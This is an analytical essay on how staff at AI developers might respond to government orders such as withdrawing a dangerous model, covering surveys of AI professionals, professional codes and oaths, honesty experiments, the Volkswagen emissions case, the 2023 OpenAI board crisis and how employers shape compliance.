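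A licence therefore lets the state act against an individual without going through the employer or proving a crime. It can also make disclosure a personal duty. American states require doctors to report certain infectious diseases, even if their hospital would prefer to keep an outbreak quiet. AI researchers have no comparable professional duty to report dangerous test results to the authorities.

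AI staff are less unusual than they look in the table, however, because most American engineers have no licence either. State laws generally exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, on the grounds that the company is responsible for its products. Someone who designs car brakes for a large company is therefore in much the same legal position as someone who trains AI models.

AI staff also seem not to regard protecting the public as chiefly their own job. In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked employees of American AI companies who should be responsible for mitigating the negative consequences of new AI technologies. Nearly all of the 62 people who answered named national governments, and 91 per cent named companies. They ranked individual researchers least responsible. Yet almost everyone surveyed agreed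 that they regularly think about the potential consequences of the technology they work on. A government might welcome this combination, since people who think safety is the state's job have some reason to accept its directions. It is less helpful for candour, which depends on individuals feeling responsible for reporting what they know.

AI engineers and researchers are an expert occupation with some professional ideals and almost no professional institutions. If a government helped them become a full profession, their professional bodies could end up obstructing its policies, as has happened in medicine. The American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in executions. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline any doctor who did so, which helped halt executions in the state. The state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board had exceeded its powers,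 because the law required a doctor to be present. An organised AI profession might obstruct a defence ministry or a safety regulator in the same way.

Strong norms can also develop without a licence. American journalists have no licensing board, but some have gone to jail rather than name a source to a court, as Judith Miller of the *New York Times* did for 85 days in 2005. Other reporters and editors would have thought less of her if she had given in at once. AI staff could plausibly develop an equally firm norm. Whether it helped a government would depend on its content, since the journalists' norm is to withhold information that officials want.

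### Loyalty to the field and loyalty to the employer

Alvin Gouldner, another American sociologist, studied the staff of a small college in the 1950s and distinguished two kinds of employee, which he called cosmopolitans and locals. Cosmopolitans cared most about their specialised skills, looked to colleagues elsewhere for approval and felt little loyalty to the college. Locals were loyal to the college, less committed to a specialism and looked to people inside for approval. Barney Glaser later found scientists at a government medical research organisation who were both, because the organisation wanted the same good science that their field rewarded.

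Many staff at AI developers probably resemble Glaser's scientists. A researcher who joined Anthropic to work on safety may see no difference between serving the field and serving the company, at least until the company does something the field regards as reckless. Neither cosmopolitans nor locals are loyal to the government as such, but cosmopolitans are more likely to tell an official something that embarrasses their employer, and they can leave more easily. Locals are likely to carry out a government order if the company accepts it and to delay if the company is fighting it.

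At least five identities compete among AI developers' staff. Each would affect how staff respond to two hypothetical lawful orders, one requiring their company to withdraw a dangerous model and the other requiring it to supply the armed forces with a version that has fewer safeguards.

Someone who thinks of himself mainly as an academic scientist values open publication and criticism. He would probably describe the model's faults to an official quite freely, because scientists are supposed to report even disappointing results. He might accept either order but object strongly to a ban on publishing what he learned. Respondents to a survey by Aiken and colleagues often chose restrictions on publishing as one of the drawbacks of defence work.

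Software engineers are used to turning vague requests into exact tasks. If a regulator ordered an AI system withdrawn, an engineer would ask which versions the order covers, when they must be withdrawn, and how to confirm that the withdrawal worked. This habit helps engineers carry out orders quickly and completely. The risk is that an engineer treats the order like any other task and does whatever her manager wrote down, even if the manager has quietly narrowed the regulator's request.

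Safety researchers judge an order by whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. They would tend to welcome the withdrawal and oppose the military version, so a government that had relied on their help with the first order might be surprised by their opposition to the second. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly resigned in July 2026 over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

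An employee who identifies with the company waits to hear what its leaders have decided. He may own shares in it and may believe the world is safer if it stays ahead of its competitors. A government therefore gets quick results from such employees when the chief executive agrees with its order, and very poor results when the chief executive disagrees.

AI staff are also citizens, who can vote, campaign and give money. Mission Local found that Google DeepMind employees had given at least $320,000 to federal election races in 2025 and 2026, although $250,000 of that came from a single engineer and went to a group that favours regulation. Citizens are used to losing elections and obeying the resulting laws, so seeing themselves as citizens may be what best prepares staff to carry out an order they dislike. But many people who work on AI in the United States are not American citizens, and they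 may not feel that the American government represents them.

Most employees have several of these identities, and different orders bring out different ones. Asking only whether AI staff support the government is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

### What the surveys found

Aiken and colleagues surveyed American AI professionals in 2020, two years after protests at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for recognising objects in images. They used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at companies in six metropolitan areas, and emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May. About 4 per cent (160 people) replied. Removing any mention of defence from a trial invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate, so the low rate may have had little to do with the subject of defence.

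The researchers asked respondents whether they generally felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project that the Department of Defense funded through a grant or contract. Of the 140 people who answered, 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and less than a quarter negative. The researchers also described a hypothetical contract to each respondent and varied its purpose at random. When the project would predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 per cent when it would give American soldiers augmented reality headsets for the battlefield.

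These groups were very small. The 42 per cent is 8 people out of 19, and sampling error alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 64 per cent. The gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects is still large enough to take seriously, and Aiken and colleagues found it statistically significant.

They also asked 75 people how far they trusted organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". More than three-quarters trusted their own employer a fair amount or a great deal, and about as many trusted academia. Only a minority trusted the US government or the US military that much. This is awkward for a government whose order conflicts with the employer's wishes, although trusting an organisation to develop AI is different from accepting its right to regulate AI.

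A 2019 survey, published in 2021, had drawn similar answers from machine-learning researchers with papers at two leading conferences. The 524 respondents, about 17 per cent of those invited, were asked how far they trusted different bodies to shape AI in the public interest. They put the most trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and were conducted before most of today's AI workforce joined the companies that now matter most, so they are a poor guide to current opinion.

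CSET, which published the 2020 survey, found in a later comparison that most technology workers in a second survey were also comfortable working on Defense Department projects. Their answers again varied with how the department would use the technology.

The best recent evidence on regulation comes from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025). Pew listed authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, which ranged from technical meetings to events on ethics and business. It emailed 7,933 of them and received 1,013 usable replies, about 13 per cent. Few people answered the first invitations, so Pew paused the survey, rewrote the invitations and added a $25 gift card. The survey ended in October 2024, before the presidential election.

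Pew asked experts whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of these experts, 56 per cent chose "not far enough" and 21 per cent were unsure. However, 53 per cent also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Experts like these might well accept withdrawal orders in principle but dispute the technical grounds for a specific one.

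Employers may influence some of these opinions. In the chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain and colleagues report that 60 per cent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in private business. Working for a company may lead people to trust companies, or people who already trust companies may choose to work for one. The two groups had similar views of the government's competence, so the private-sector experts were not especially hostile to the state.

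The UCL survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, is much larger but less directly about government. Its report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), covers researchers' values, their expectations of AI and their views on giving the public a voice. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from the results that researchers in general are not concerned about this threat. If so, the safety researchers who dominate public debate about the leading developers may not represent people who work on AI more broadly.

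Opinion also depends on what a government proposes to regulate. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports answers, on a scale from −2 to +2, about AI systems that might have experiences of their own. Members of the public leaned towards regulating such systems now (an average of 0.81), while AI researchers were almost evenly divided (−0.09). The researchers clearly rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems (−1.17) and wanted developers to adopt safeguards now (0.79). They seem to have preferred precautions by developers to immediate legislation, at least on this rather speculative subject.

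Other surveys collect AI experts' predictions, which are even less direct evidence of what the experts themselves would do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for example, collected researchers' forecasts of AI progress and its effects. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 experts. It reports that 75 per cent expect private bodies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over governments, but an engineer could expect this and still carry out every lawful order.

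All these surveys are limited by who chooses to answer. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had ignored an invitation to one survey because she generally does not reply to strangers who want more work from her. She suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard would be more likely to take part. Senior staff who could authorise the shutdown of a model may be the least likely to respond.

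None of these surveys was designed to sample the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 2020 survey came fairly close, because it reached employees of 62 companies, but it is six years old and included very few people from each. Pew's category of private business ranges from researchers at leading developers to consultants who spoke at trade conferences.

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 people at the leading developers signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. An early copy of the list of signatories, which akrolsmir (2026) posted online as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

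The signatures show that many people at competing companies will take a public position together, which is one thing members of a profession do. But nobody knows how many of their colleagues saw the statement and declined to sign. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so his employees showed little independence by signing. Even so, 267 people on the early list, nearly a quarter of it, withheld their names.

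### Why opinions are a poor guide to conduct

Even a perfect survey of AI staff might not predict what they would do when they received an order. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to ask whether these establishments would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90 per cent of those that replied said they would not. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the front desk, but surveys of companies have the same problem, since a policy manager may fill in the questionnaire while an engineer shuts down the servers.

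The psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies in 1969 and found that the correlation between people's attitudes and their behaviour was rarely above 0.3. Suppose half of a company's engineers support a new reporting rule, half oppose it, and half of all the engineers follow it. A correlation of 0.3 would then mean that 65 per cent of supporters and 35 per cent of opponents follow the rule. Someone who knew an engineer's opinion could predict whether that engineer follows the rule only a little better than by guessing.

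Later psychologists showed that answers to a question predict behaviour better when the question closely matches that behaviour. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that the two should concern the same action, target, setting and time. Pew's question about whether regulation will go far enough matches none of these for an engineer whose manager tells them to withdraw a profitable model by midnight. Aiken and colleagues came closer by describing a specific contract and asking what people would do if their employer bid for it. Most of those who disliked a battlefield project expected to avoid working on it or to raise concerns with a superior, and very few expected to resign or protest in public. If they predicted their own behaviour correctly, officials would see projects struggle to find staff but would rarely see open refusal.

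People can misjudge how they or others will respond to authority. Before Stanley Milgram ran his first well-known obedience experiment in the early 1960s, he asked a group of psychology students how many participants would follow instructions to give a stranger what seemed to be the strongest electric shock. They expected about 1 per cent on average, but 26 of the 40 participants did. Critics have since argued that some participants doubted the shocks were real. The experimenter was in the room, and when Milgram later had him give instructions by telephone, obedience fell sharply. For an AI engineer, the authority who is physically present is nearly always a manager, while a regulator is at best a remote one.

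## What codes, oaths and professional identity change in behaviour

Members of an occupation write codes and swear oaths partly because good intentions weaken under pressure from a manager. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has had a code since 1972 and revised it in 2018. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main society for electrical engineers, also has one.

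An AI engineer who followed the ACM code to the letter would be fairly responsive to government. Members must obey laws and regulations unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. Anyone who breaks a rule on those grounds must accept responsibility, which rules out quietly ignoring it. Members must also report signs of risks that could cause harm, and may have to go outside the company if its leaders do nothing. The IEEE code commits members to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, but does not specify whom they should tell. The weak point for a government is the ACM code's exception for compelling ethical reasons, because each engineer judges which reasons are compelling.

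### Does reading a code change decisions?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version of it. They told the other half only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants chose one of two courses of action or said they were unsure.

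Among both students and professionals, those who had seen the code did not differ significantly on any dilemma from those who had not. In a dilemma modelled on Volkswagen's emissions cheating, the published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43 per cent) were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not (38 per cent). They gave this answer even though they could have claimed, at no disadvantage to themselves, that they would refuse.

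The samples are too small to show that the code has no effect. Allowing only for sampling error, the true effect on the Volkswagen dilemma could be anywhere from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 24. The researchers had also told both groups that their employer cared about ethics, so they measured only what the code added to that message.

Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more than seeing the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen after the questionnaire would write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. Those 19 may have cared more about such issues, or guessed which answer the researchers wanted. McNamara and colleagues also note that Volkswagen's software engineers raised objections with management but did not take them to the authorities. An engineer can feel that objecting internally satisfies a general duty to behave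 ethically, but regulators do not learn of the problem that way.

Research on other occupations is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies that found fewer unethical decisions where people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. In one of the six, Donald McCabe, Linda Treviño and Kenneth Butterfield surveyed college graduates who worked in business. Those whose employers had a code reported less misconduct of their own, especially if the employer put effort into applying it. However, honest companies may be more likely to put effort into applying a code, and people may not admit to misconduct in a survey.

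### When professional identity makes people less honest

A strong professional identity helps a government only if the norms that come with it favour honesty. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. About half, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them. The rest answered other questions, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but the researchers paid participants only if their total at least matched that of a random person from a pilot study. Nobody could tell whether a particular employee had lied, but honest reports from a large group should average about 50 per cent wins.

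Employees who had answered the television questions reported wins on 51.6 per cent of tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had just been thinking about their work reported wins on 58.2 per cent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.033). If nobody reported a win as a loss, this group misreported about 16 per cent of its losing tosses as wins.

The same reminder had no significant effect on 133 people in other industries. If anything, they became slightly more honest. Collins points out in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* that those reminded of their work reported about 3 percentage points fewer wins. Villeval (2014), in *Professional identity can increase dishonesty*, suggests that reminders of their profession might make doctors more altruistic and police officers more willing to enforce punishment.

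Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo ran almost the same task, for about $14 a toss, with 768 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East (*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, 2019). They also tested people outside banking, including financial regulators. The reminder had no significant effect on any of these groups.

| Participants | Number | Average wins out of ten, not reminded of work | Average wins out of ten, reminded of work |
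|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers, Cohn and colleagues | 128 | 5.16 | 5.82 |
| Bankers, Asia-Pacific | 620 | 5.30 | 5.40 |
| Bankers, Middle East | 148 | 5.49 | 5.69 |
| Employees outside banking, Asia-Pacific | 242 | 5.48 | 5.85 |
| Financial regulators, Europe | 205 | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Financial regulators, Middle East | 67 | 5.11 | 5.03 |

The studies contradict each other less than it seems. Cohn and colleagues found an effect of about two-thirds of a coin toss, but their sample was so small that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.3 tosses. In the much larger Asia-Pacific sample, the plausible range is −0.2 to 0.4 tosses. An effect of 0.2 tosses would therefore fit all three groups of bankers, but it would hardly justify calling a whole industry's culture dishonest.

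The banks also differed, as Cohn and colleagues' participants included traders and asset managers, while Rahwan and colleagues had only commercial banks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two agreed to take part. Banks that were confident of their culture may have been the most willing to participate. Researchers who ask AI developers for access to their staff are likely to face the same selection problem.

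Cohn and colleagues' questions reminded people of their employer as well as their occupation, so the experiment cannot show which identity affected their behaviour. AI staff's loyalties to their field and their company can conflict, so which identity is on their minds could affect how candid they are with a regulator.

### Oaths and reminders

Cohn and colleagues proposed a professional oath for bankers but acknowledged, in their 2014 summary for the University of Zurich, that nobody had yet tested whether one would work. According to Kruger's master's thesis, the Dutch government introduced an oath in April 2015. In it, bank employees swear or promise to act ethically and to weigh the interests of everyone affected.

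*The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022) reports an experiment in which professional auditors confronted 201 Dutch financial advisers with a conflict of interest. Advisers were less likely to put the bank's interests first when the auditor referred directly to the oath. The effect was smaller than Dutch regulators had predicted, which suggests that officials may expect too much of oaths. Dutch law already required the advisers to take the oath, so the experiment tested the effect of a reminder and cannot show whether taking the oath had changed their behaviour.

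A much larger experiment did compare people who took an oath with people who did not. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Their preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, reports that 10 of the 21 oaths they tried significantly improved tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect, and experts failed to predict which oaths would work best.

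These players took the oath just before the game. An AI engineer might take one on joining a company and receive a government order three years later, so a reminder attached to the order may do more good. But the evidence that reminders work is mixed. In an experiment published in 2008, people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but a large group of laboratories repeated it ten years later and found no such effect.

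### Does officer training teach deference?

Military training is far longer and more intense than taking an oath, so if institutions can teach deference to civilians, armies should be good at it. There is little evidence that they are. Surveys of serving officers cannot separate what training taught them from what they believed when they joined. Jerald Bachman and colleagues followed American school leavers and found that those who enlisted had held more pro-military views than their classmates before they joined.

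The United States has trained tens of thousands of foreign officers, partly to teach them respect for civilian control. Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley (2017) examined 189 countries between 1970 and 2009 and found that sending more officers to the American programmes raised the probability of a coup. They argue that training strengthens the armed forces relative to the government. Tomislav Ruby and Douglas Gibler (2010), however, linked American military education to democratisation abroad. Governments choose which officers to send, so neither study shows conclusively what effect the training itself has.

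Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led a coup in Mali in 2012, had attended several courses in the United States. General Carter Ham, then head of the US Africa Command, said in 2013 that American training in Mali had focused on tactical and technical matters and had probably spent too little time on values and ethics. His explanation counts against Huntington's hope that people who master a craft will also learn to stay out of politics. Similarly, teaching AI engineers to test models for dangerous abilities may not make them more willing to accept a regulator's decision about the results.

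### What makes a norm bind

People can follow a norm only if they can tell when it applies. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, a joint code of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, warns in its preamble that without details, aspirations can become "high sounding but empty". A duty to serve the public interest gives little guidance to an engineer who discovers that a withdrawn model is still running on a forgotten server. A more useful rule would require anyone who knows of such a copy to tell a named official within 24 hours, even if a manager has already reported that the work is complete. Colleagues could then agree on whether someone had broken the rule. Experts could not predict which honesty oaths would work, so it would be sensible to test the wording before relying on it.

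Professional norms also depend on colleagues noticing when someone breaks them. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm when they expect enough others to follow it and believe that those others expect the same of them. West Point, the US Army's academy, reinforces these expectations through an honour code that forbids cadets to lie, cheat or steal, or to tolerate those who do. In 2020 the academy nevertheless accused more than 70 cadets of cheating in a mathematics exam taken remotely during the pandemic. AI developers often restrict what one team may know about another's work, which, like a remote exam, leaves fewer colleagues in a position to object.

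Sanctions matter because some people will ignore their colleagues' disapproval. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, stress that software engineering has no sanctions comparable to medicine's. The Dutch bankers' oath falls between the two. A disciplinary board can fine a bank employee up to €25,000 or ban them from the industry for up to three years. In the inequality introduced earlier, such penalties make the consequences of getting caught more severe, and they may also strengthen conscience if staff take them as a sign that the rule is serious. Rewards can undo these effects. Environmental auditors in Gujarat, for example, reported more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

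Practising a norm may matter as much as how it is worded. In 2009 surgeons reported that the death rate among surgical patients fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a short safety checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, the rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without learning to work differently, although they also had fewer deaths to prevent. An AI developer that wants its staff to speak up during a government withdrawal order should probably have them rehearse it, including awkward moments such as correcting a manager in front of an official.

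### An experiment with AI developers' staff

None of these studies examined how an AI developer's staff respond to a government order. Their participants mostly faced small temptations, alone and for a few minutes, whereas an engineer who receives an order works in a team and may have a manager who wants the order to fail. The studies also measured honesty or ethical choices in general, rather than whether people carry out orders.

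A regulator and several developers could test this with drills on an isolated copy of a model. Staff would know that a drill might come during the year, but not when, as with fire drills. Researchers would randomly assign some teams to the company's usual ethics training. The others would sign up to a specific duty to be candid with officials and rehearse it every three months. Months later, each team would receive an order to withdraw the model. Half the managers in each group would fully support the order, and the other half would hint that a partial job was good enough. While carrying out the order, every team would find a running copy of the model that the regulator had not listed.

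The researchers would record how long the withdrawal took, how many copies the team missed, and whether anyone who objected did so openly. An official would then interview each employee separately to see who mentioned the unlisted copy without being asked. A few teams should instead receive an order that plainly exceeds the regulator's powers, such as a demand for a journalist's conversations with the model. If the training made staff more likely to obey that order too, it would have taught them to submit to officials rather than to respect the law.

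The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that half the employees with ordinary training would volunteer the fact, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent. Each group would need about 167 people if employees behaved independently, but teammates influence each other. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' behaviour, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, which gives about 234 people, or 47 teams, in each group. Testing whether the training works less well under a reluctant manager would require several times as many.

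Several large developers together could supply that many people, but if only the most confident companies volunteered, the results would overstate how well the industry as a whole would do. A regulator could avoid this by making participation compulsory. A drill would still be easier to obey than a real order, because the company loses no revenue when its staff withdraw an isolated copy. If the training failed even in a drill, a government would have good reason not to rely on it, but success would not show that staff would behave as well when obeying could ruin their employer.

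## How employers stand between their staff and the state

The engineers who carry out a government order usually hear about it from a manager, in the manager's words and alongside their other work. Their employer also pays them, decides which systems they can access and which outsiders they may talk to, and can dismiss them. Their response to a government therefore depends heavily on how their employer directs them.

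### Markets, bureaucracies and clans

The management scholar William Ouchi described the parts division of a large company, where 22 purchasing employees bought about 100,000 different items a year and about 1,400 employees worked in the warehouse that stored them. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) attributes the difference in staffing to how the company controlled each group. Buyers asked three or four manufacturers for a price and chose among the offers, so the company could rely mostly on competition to check their work. In the warehouse, foremen had to watch people work and compare what they saw with written rules.

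Ouchi called the first kind of control a market and the second a bureaucracy. He added a third, the clan, whose members have absorbed the organisation's aims so thoroughly that nobody needs to watch them closely. *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (1980) sets out where each works best.

| Form of control | What people must accept | What tells them how to act | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
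| Market | Fair exchange | Prices | Results are easy to measure, even if people want different things |
| Bureaucracy | Fair exchange and the authority of superiors | Rules | People's aims differ somewhat, and results are fairly hard to measure |
| Clan | Fair exchange, authority and shared values | Traditions | People want the same things, though results are very hard to measure |

Real organisations mix all three. AI developers give their staff equity, restrict who can change what, and appeal to a shared mission. Ouchi uses a corporate research laboratory as his example of a clan, because managers there cannot prescribe the steps to a discovery and may wait decades to learn its value. AI developers can measure more of their researchers' work, since a new model gets test scores within days. But they cannot easily measure whether someone looked hard enough for a dangerous ability, so they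 depend on researchers who care about finding it.

### Shares as a reason to obey or to evade

Equity, meaning shares or similar rights in the company, gives employees a personal interest in the company's value, which a government can affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawing a model would cut the company's value by 5 per cent, while getting caught evading the order would cut it by 15 per cent, counting fines, lost customers and the withdrawal itself. An engineer with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if the company complies. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, evasion costs her 0.2 × 15 = 3 per cent on average, or $60,000, so her shares give her a reason to evade. If the chance is 40 per cent, the average cost rises to 6 per cent, or $120,000, and she has a reason to comply. Better inspection can thus change the financial incentives of a whole workforce, even if officials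 never speak to most of them.

The risk of losing equity can also keep people quiet. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox published the terms, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. OpenAI released former employees from the obligation and said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity.

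Such a threat can work even if the company never carries it out. Someone who has signed a promise of lifelong silence may well assume that it also bars them from talking to regulators. Whistleblower law limits what a company can forbid, but few people would risk most of their savings on their own reading of it.

### Approval chains and the Volkswagen case

A bureaucracy works because employees accept that their superiors may tell them what to do, within limits. At an AI developer, access controls reinforce this by stopping engineers from changing a live system without approval. Once a senior manager approves withdrawing a system, the withdrawal becomes an ordinary task with an owner and a deadline, and engineers with no opinion about regulation will probably do it competently.

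If nobody senior approves the withdrawal, the same controls stop a willing engineer from acting alone. This is mostly good, because otherwise any employee could switch off the company's products. But it also lets a few managers block an order that hundreds of their staff would gladly carry out. Ouchi suggests that a manageable set of rules can cover 90 per cent of events, leaving superiors to decide the rest. A company's first withdrawal order probably falls outside that 90 per cent, so the decision goes to superiors, who have the most to lose from the withdrawal.

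At Volkswagen, engineers and managers sided with their employer against the regulator for years. In 2014 American officials began asking why the company's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in tests, and employees gave them false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015 one employee disobeyed his superiors and told a California official the truth, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating the following month. Around the same time, a company lawyer hinted that an order to preserve documents was coming, and about forty employees deleted files.

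The head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that he blamed a couple of software engineers for the company's emissions cheating. American courts sent two people to prison, an engineer named James Liang and a manager named Oliver Schmidt, who had dealt with the regulators. Liang's lawyer argued that his client had acted out of misguided loyalty to his employer. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who denies wrongdoing. He never stood trial in the United States, and a German court suspended his trial in Germany because of his ill health. In May 2025 a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison.

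Most of the people who received prison sentences came from the middle of the hierarchy, and doing what the company wanted did not protect them. An AI engineer who receives a doubtful instruction would be wise to ask for it in writing. A written instruction would also help investigators find out who gave it, which for a government is one advantage of a bureaucracy over a clan.

### Shared mission and the revolt at OpenAI

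AI developers recruit many people who believe in the company's mission. Ouchi argues that a clan can direct its members more firmly than explicit rules do, because members who understand the organisation's philosophy can work out what to do when no rule applies. Staff who share a mission to make AI safe may therefore track down forgotten copies of a withdrawn model without being asked, or resist a government order they think harmful even when their managers want to comply.

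Officials also find a clan hard to understand. New members take years to learn its traditions, according to Ouchi, so an inspector who visits for a week is unlikely to learn what the staff take for granted. Ouchi also thought that clans cope badly with turnover and with people from different backgrounds. AI developers have grown fast and often lose staff to each other, so their sense of mission probably guides staff less reliably than it did when everyone knew each other.

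In November 2023, OpenAI had about 770 employees. A non-profit board controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November the board removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

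Loyalty may have led staff to sign the letter, but they also had a financial reason. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the deal at risk. The board had also explained itself badly, so staff had little reason to take its side. Nobody can tell from the letter how many people signed because of the mission, the shares, affection for Altman or because their colleagues had signed.

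The employees broke no law by threatening to resign, yet the board, which had the legal right to decide, had to back down because it could not run the company without them. A government that ordered something equally unpopular might face the same threat. But its orders, unlike the board's, can bind Microsoft too, so staff who dislike a rule that covers every developer in the country cannot escape it by moving to another one.

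### How companies help to decide what the law means

Laws are often much vaguer than the orders discussed so far, where the only question was whether staff would carry them out. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), the American sociologist Lauren Edelman traced personnel practices in 52 organisations to study how employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. She found that the laws made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate in general. As a result, more employers adopted formal protections for employees, including procedures for hearing complaints.

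Edelman's next major article, in 1992, dealt with the content of the law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance. Edelman thought employers had the most room to do this where a law was vague, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote policies. These showed outsiders that the company took the law seriously, but some changed little about who got hired or promoted. Edelman later argued that judges came to accept such offices and policies as evidence of compliance, and so took their understanding of the law partly from the companies it was supposed to govern.

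AI law gives developers a similar opportunity. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the companies set out much of the detail in their own safety frameworks. An engineer who follows her company's framework exactly may sincerely believe that she is doing what the law requires. If the company has set its danger threshold high to suit itself, she will help defeat the law's purpose without refusing an instruction or lying. Her professional norms will do little to prevent this, because she sees nothing to object to.

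Edelman's earlier findings are more encouraging, because employers responded to civil rights law partly by extending protections that no statute had spelled out. Companies that want to look legitimate sometimes do more than the law requires. A regulator can make that more likely by checking results as well as paperwork, and by asking engineers what instructions they actually received.

### The people who deal with inspectors

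Compliance staff do much of the work of turning rules into workplace practice. In *Governing Inside the Organization*, Gray and Silbey (2014) drew on interviews and observation from a Canadian factory, truck drivers and university laboratories. They found that people in the same organisation might see a regulator as a threat, an ally or an obstacle. Factory workers, who rarely dealt with inspectors and had little control over their work, saw regulators as a threat. The factory put on a show of safety when outsiders visited. University safety officers saw regulators as allies and dealt with them often.

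Professors had great expertise and independence but little contact with regulators, whom they regarded as an obstacle to research. One scientist complained about a rule that jars of chemical waste must be capped, and asked whether he was breaking the law if 72 of his 75 jars had caps. When the laboratory of one of a university's most famous scientists failed an inspection, university staff often fixed the problems themselves instead of insisting that the scientist do it.

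AI researchers resemble the professors, and the most sought-after ones resemble the stars. An official who wants candour from them should probably meet them in person, since researchers whose company sends only lawyers to meetings have to imagine what the regulator is like. Gray and Silbey propose the link between someone's position and their view of regulators as a hypothesis, which they had not yet tested systematically. They also warn that contact achieves little if inspectors don't understand the technology. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, American inspectors freely admitted that on some technical matters they had to trust the drilling companies.

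Contact between junior and senior staff also matters. Gray and Silbey discuss a study by Katherine Kellogg of two hospitals that had to cut trainee surgeons' working week from about 120 hours to 80. First-year trainees in both hospitals wanted the change, and some senior surgeons opposed it. Only one hospital managed the cut. Staff of different ranks there met in places such as lunchrooms and came to a common view of the rule. Junior engineers who think their company should obey an order may similarly need somewhere to find out that a few senior people agree with them.

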